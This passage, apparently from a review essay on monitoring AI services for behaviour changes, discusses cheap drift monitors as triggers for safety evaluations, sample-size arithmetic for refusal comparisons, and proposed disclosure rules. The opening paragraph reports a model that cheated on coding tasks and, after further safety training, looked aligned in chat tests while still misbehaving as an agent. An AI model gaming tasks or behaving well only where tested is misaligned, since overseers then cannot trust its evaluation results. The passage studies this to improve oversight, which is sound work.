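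He also describes an experiment by other researchers in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Tracking only its chat scores would have shown a recovery that did not extend to its agent work. Tests that resemble real tasks reduce this risk, but they cost more to run and grade.

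### Using a cheap monitor as a trigger

The main reply to these objections is that a cheap monitor does not have to explain a change. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running it often and investigating each alarm more thoroughly. A tester who runs a safety evaluation only after an alarm also doesn't have to search noisy safety scores for the date of the change.

A tester tracking 20 endpoints would get about 17 alarms a year at the rate in the field study. The tester would need about 3,600 prompts before each change and 3,600 after it to have a 90% chance of confirming a fall in refusals from 90% to 87%, with a 5% risk of any false positive across all 17 comparisons. Each follow-up can serve as the baseline for that endpoint's next change, so the first year would take about 130,000 prompts in total. Sending 200 prompts a day to every endpoint would take nearly 1.5 million.

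The safety scores do not trigger the alarm, so the estimated fall in those scores is not inflated the way it is when a score has only just passed its own threshold. But the tester has to collect the baseline before the change.

The follow-up can start with the individual answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The tester can then read the answers where the outcomes differ, though a difference is not necessarily a failure. Some differences will appear even if nothing has changed. Kaplan reports that in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions, asking the same version again produced different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The tester should therefore also compare repeated answers from the old version while it is still available. Kaplan's results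 also suggest running the follow-up with the model's reasoning both on and off.

Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure rules under which a provider's duties would depend on the signal. A large enough drift in a service's general behaviour would require the provider to update its documentation. A significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts would require a full new evaluation. The provider would also have to log any change to a system prompt, filter or routing policy within a set time. Under these rules, an alarm from a one-token monitor would not by itself require the provider to repeat its safety tests.

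They acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to a fixed set of prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them private. Rotation can create a step in the scores, because a new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Running both sets on the same days before each switch would let the tester measure that step.

A trigger can save money only on changes that it detects. If a provider loosened a weapons filter but left the model alone, the monitor would not detect the change and the follow-up would not run. Testers therefore still need to run some safety evaluations on a regular schedule, including on services whose probabilities have not changed.
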